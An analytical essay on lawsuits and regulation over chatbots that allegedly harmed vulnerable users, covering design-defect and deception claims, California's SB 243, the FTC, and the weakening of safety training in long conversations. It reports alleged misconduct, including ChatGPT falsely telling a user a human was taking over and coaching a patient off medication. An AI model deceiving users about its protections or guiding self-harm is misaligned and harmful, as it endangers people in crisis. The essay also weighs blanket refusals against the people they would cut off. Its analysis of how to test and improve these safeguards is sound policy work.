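The Raines base their alternative on what OpenAI could already do. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they point out in their complaint that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to refuse some requests automatically, including those that would infringe copyright, and could shut down dangerous chats. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from her medication, make the same comparison. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", they state in their complaint, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful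 Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

The comparison shows that OpenAI could give a refusal priority over a user's wishes, but not that the same refusal would work as well for self-harm. A filter can compare an answer with a stored copy of a song, but it has to infer from a conversation whether someone is in danger. A mistaken refusal could also do more harm. Someone who can't get a song's lyrics loses very little, but the Raines want the court to order ChatGPT to end any conversation that mentions suicide, which would also cut off a bereaved father, or a frightened girl who has just told someone for the first time. A system that refuses to discuss methods, keeps talking, and brings in a trained person when signs of danger persist looks easier to defend. Its opponents would still ask how often it wrongly alarms people.

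Claimants also have to base their case on design rather than content, because content has stronger protection under free speech law and the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts. That approach succeeded at trial against Meta and YouTube. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict for a young user, finding that the evidence supported the claim that Instagram's design features caused harm regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

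The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot, because its own words allegedly did the harm. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Refusal training is also design, but it only affects what the chatbot writes. However, a company has a weaker claim to the legal shield for websites when its own system wrote the words.

### Warnings and promises

Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), brought for Jacob Irwin, alleges that OpenAI distributed ChatGPT "without a single warning to consumers" although it knew that some would suffer depression or psychosis. To win on this point, a claimant has to show what the company knew and who would have acted on a warning. A notice on the screen may do little for a teenager already attached to a chatbot. Garcia's allegations suggest that a warning to parents might have more effect. Sewell's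 parents took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone, but the therapist treated him without knowing about the app.

Deception claims compare what a company announced about its guardrails with what it knew. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The complaints cite guardrails that are easy to get around and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes an alleged contrast between marketing the product as safe and designing it in a risky way.

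A state suing under consumer law generally doesn't have to prove that the deception caused a particular death, which makes this route easier than negligence. Proving the deception depends much on how the company worded its promise. OpenAI told CBS News that its safeguards "are designed to identify distress" (*California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*). A state would struggle to prove that false, because it only describes what the safeguards are meant to do. A claim that they identify 95% of users in distress would be more informative and much easier to disprove.

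A product can also give users false information about its own guardrails. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) reports that the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT falsely told him a human was taking over the conversation. If so, he may have believed he had a protection that did not exist.

### Protections that weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness that matters to all four routes. A spokesperson said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and are sometimes less dependable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide*, 2025). In a post published the same day, OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give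 an answer that its safeguards should have prevented (described in Watwe, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

A model bases each answer on the conversation so far. After 300 messages of jokes, role-play and despair, a single sentence about self-harm is a small part of its input, and the earlier messages make the model more likely to continue in the same tone.

Later tests suggest that the problem was real and that developers can reduce it. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) reports how often its models responded appropriately to conversations about suicide and self-harm:

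| Model | Single messages with a clear risk | Conversations of several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

The two models look almost equally safe in the first column, but the second column shows a gap of 30 points. These figures don't isolate the effect of length, because the longer conversations also presented different and probably harder situations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations, but OpenAI used its own test, so these numbers don't show which company did better. Both companies have released several models since.

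A test of single messages can't detect a guardrail that weakens during a long conversation, because it covers only the start. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of messages about self-harm when they come first, but 10% when they come after 200 others. In a test of 1,000 single messages, it would fail about ten times and score 99%. If each answer were independent, a user who sent 20 such messages late in a long conversation would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one bad answer, compared with about 18% if the failure rate had stayed at 1%. The Chinese question banks and version 1.1 of AILuminate would both miss this difference.

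A tester can measure it by sending the same message after 0, 50 and 200 earlier ones and comparing the results. The earlier messages should resemble real use, because 200 questions about algebra may not have the same effect as 200 messages about loneliness. The tester should also switch on any memory feature. In the overdose case, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT stored details of Sam Nelson's drug use and used them to personalise its later advice, so starting a new chat might not have removed the problem.

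OpenAI's acknowledgement doesn't decide the Raine case, because it came four months after Adam's death and the spokesperson said only that the company had learned of the weakness "over time". His parents have to find out when. They would have a stronger argument that OpenAI should have fixed the weakness or warned users if internal tests had revealed it by early 2025. Courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs, but that rule wouldn't exclude the earlier test results.

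### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, after both boys were harmed. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that only do customer service. A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the protocol's details online.

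If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction and for their losses, or $1,000 per violation if that is more. SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. A claimant under SB 243 could easily show that a company had no protocol or that the crisis notice never appeared. Showing that a protocol was too weak would be harder, because the law sets no success rate and no test for long conversations. The better reading is that a notice isn't enough, since the protocol must also aim to prevent the harmful content, but a company might argue that it complied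 by displaying the notice 100 times. The law leaves open whether 50 harmful messages in one night count as one violation or 50.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders were part of a study and did not allege that any company had broken the law, but the companies had to answer. The agency could therefore compare several companies' guardrails at once, which a court hearing one family's case can't easily do.

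A year later, an FTC official confirmed a wider probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If the agency sues, it can argue, much as the states do, that a company deceived its customers. It can also argue that a practice was unfair, meaning that the practice caused substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. That test resembles the weighing of risks and benefits in a design defect case.

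### What a judgment after harm can and cannot do

A lawsuit examines what happened to a real person, including details that no test designer would have invented. Adam's father told CBS News that his son mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times over seven months and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times. Courts can also force a company to hand over records. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she feared, and to keep his account locked. She had sued only days earlier, so a court can act quickly when shown a specific danger.

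AI products usually change faster than courts can judge them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind many of the coordinated cases, from its consumer app in February 2026, so a verdict on its guardrails would concern protections that OpenAI has since replaced. Compensation may also come too late if the company has run out of money, which is a practical concern for anyone who still has a claim against Character.AI after its bankruptcy.

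Courts also judge each case on its own facts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and the two estates have sued separately. A federal judge let both suits continue because whether the chatbot contributed to her death is a different question from whether it contributed to his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Nine states, including Florida, which sued in June, are now pressing many of the same claims in nine different courts, which could reach different answers.

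Even a clear verdict may not give other developers a standard to test against. If a jury finds that OpenAI should have done more for Adam, an engineer at another company won't learn whether 95% reliability after 200 messages would have been enough. A court order could be more specific, but it would bind only OpenAI. The Raines have asked for one that requires age verification, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

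Lawsuits can change products before anyone wins. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in autumn 2025, while Garcia's case was still pending, though public outrage and the fear of new laws probably contributed. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like Conway's may give claimants "false hope" about how these cases will end.

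### Should following a standard protect the company?

A standard set beforehand could give developers a number to meet, which a verdict does not. If such a standard existed for chatbots and self-harm, companies would want courts to treat compliance as a defence.

There is a fairly strong case for giving companies a legal defence if they meet a published standard. A small developer can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable in three years, but it can run a published test. The defence would encourage companies to adopt the standard early and help improve it. Claimants would gain too, because a company that failed the test would struggle to argue it had been careful.

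The opposing argument dates back to at least 1932, when a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few other tugs carried radios, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. AI companies help to write AI standards, and a standard can fall behind a product that changes every few months. If the accepted standard in 2025 had been a test of single messages, a defence based on it would have protected companies from claims about long conversations, where OpenAI had acknowledged a weakness.

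American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, which a jury may reject. California's SB 813 treats recognised audits in much the same way. SB 243 gives companies no safe harbour either, because its duties add to those under other laws.

A legislature could go somewhat further and presume that a company was careful if the product as sold passed the version of the standard in force on the day of the harm. The presumption should not cover a weakness the company had already found or been told about. For example, OpenAI told the public on 26 August 2025 that ChatGPT could fail someone late in a long conversation. Under this rule, a good score on single messages could have helped OpenAI with many claims, but not with a claim about that kind of failure after that date.
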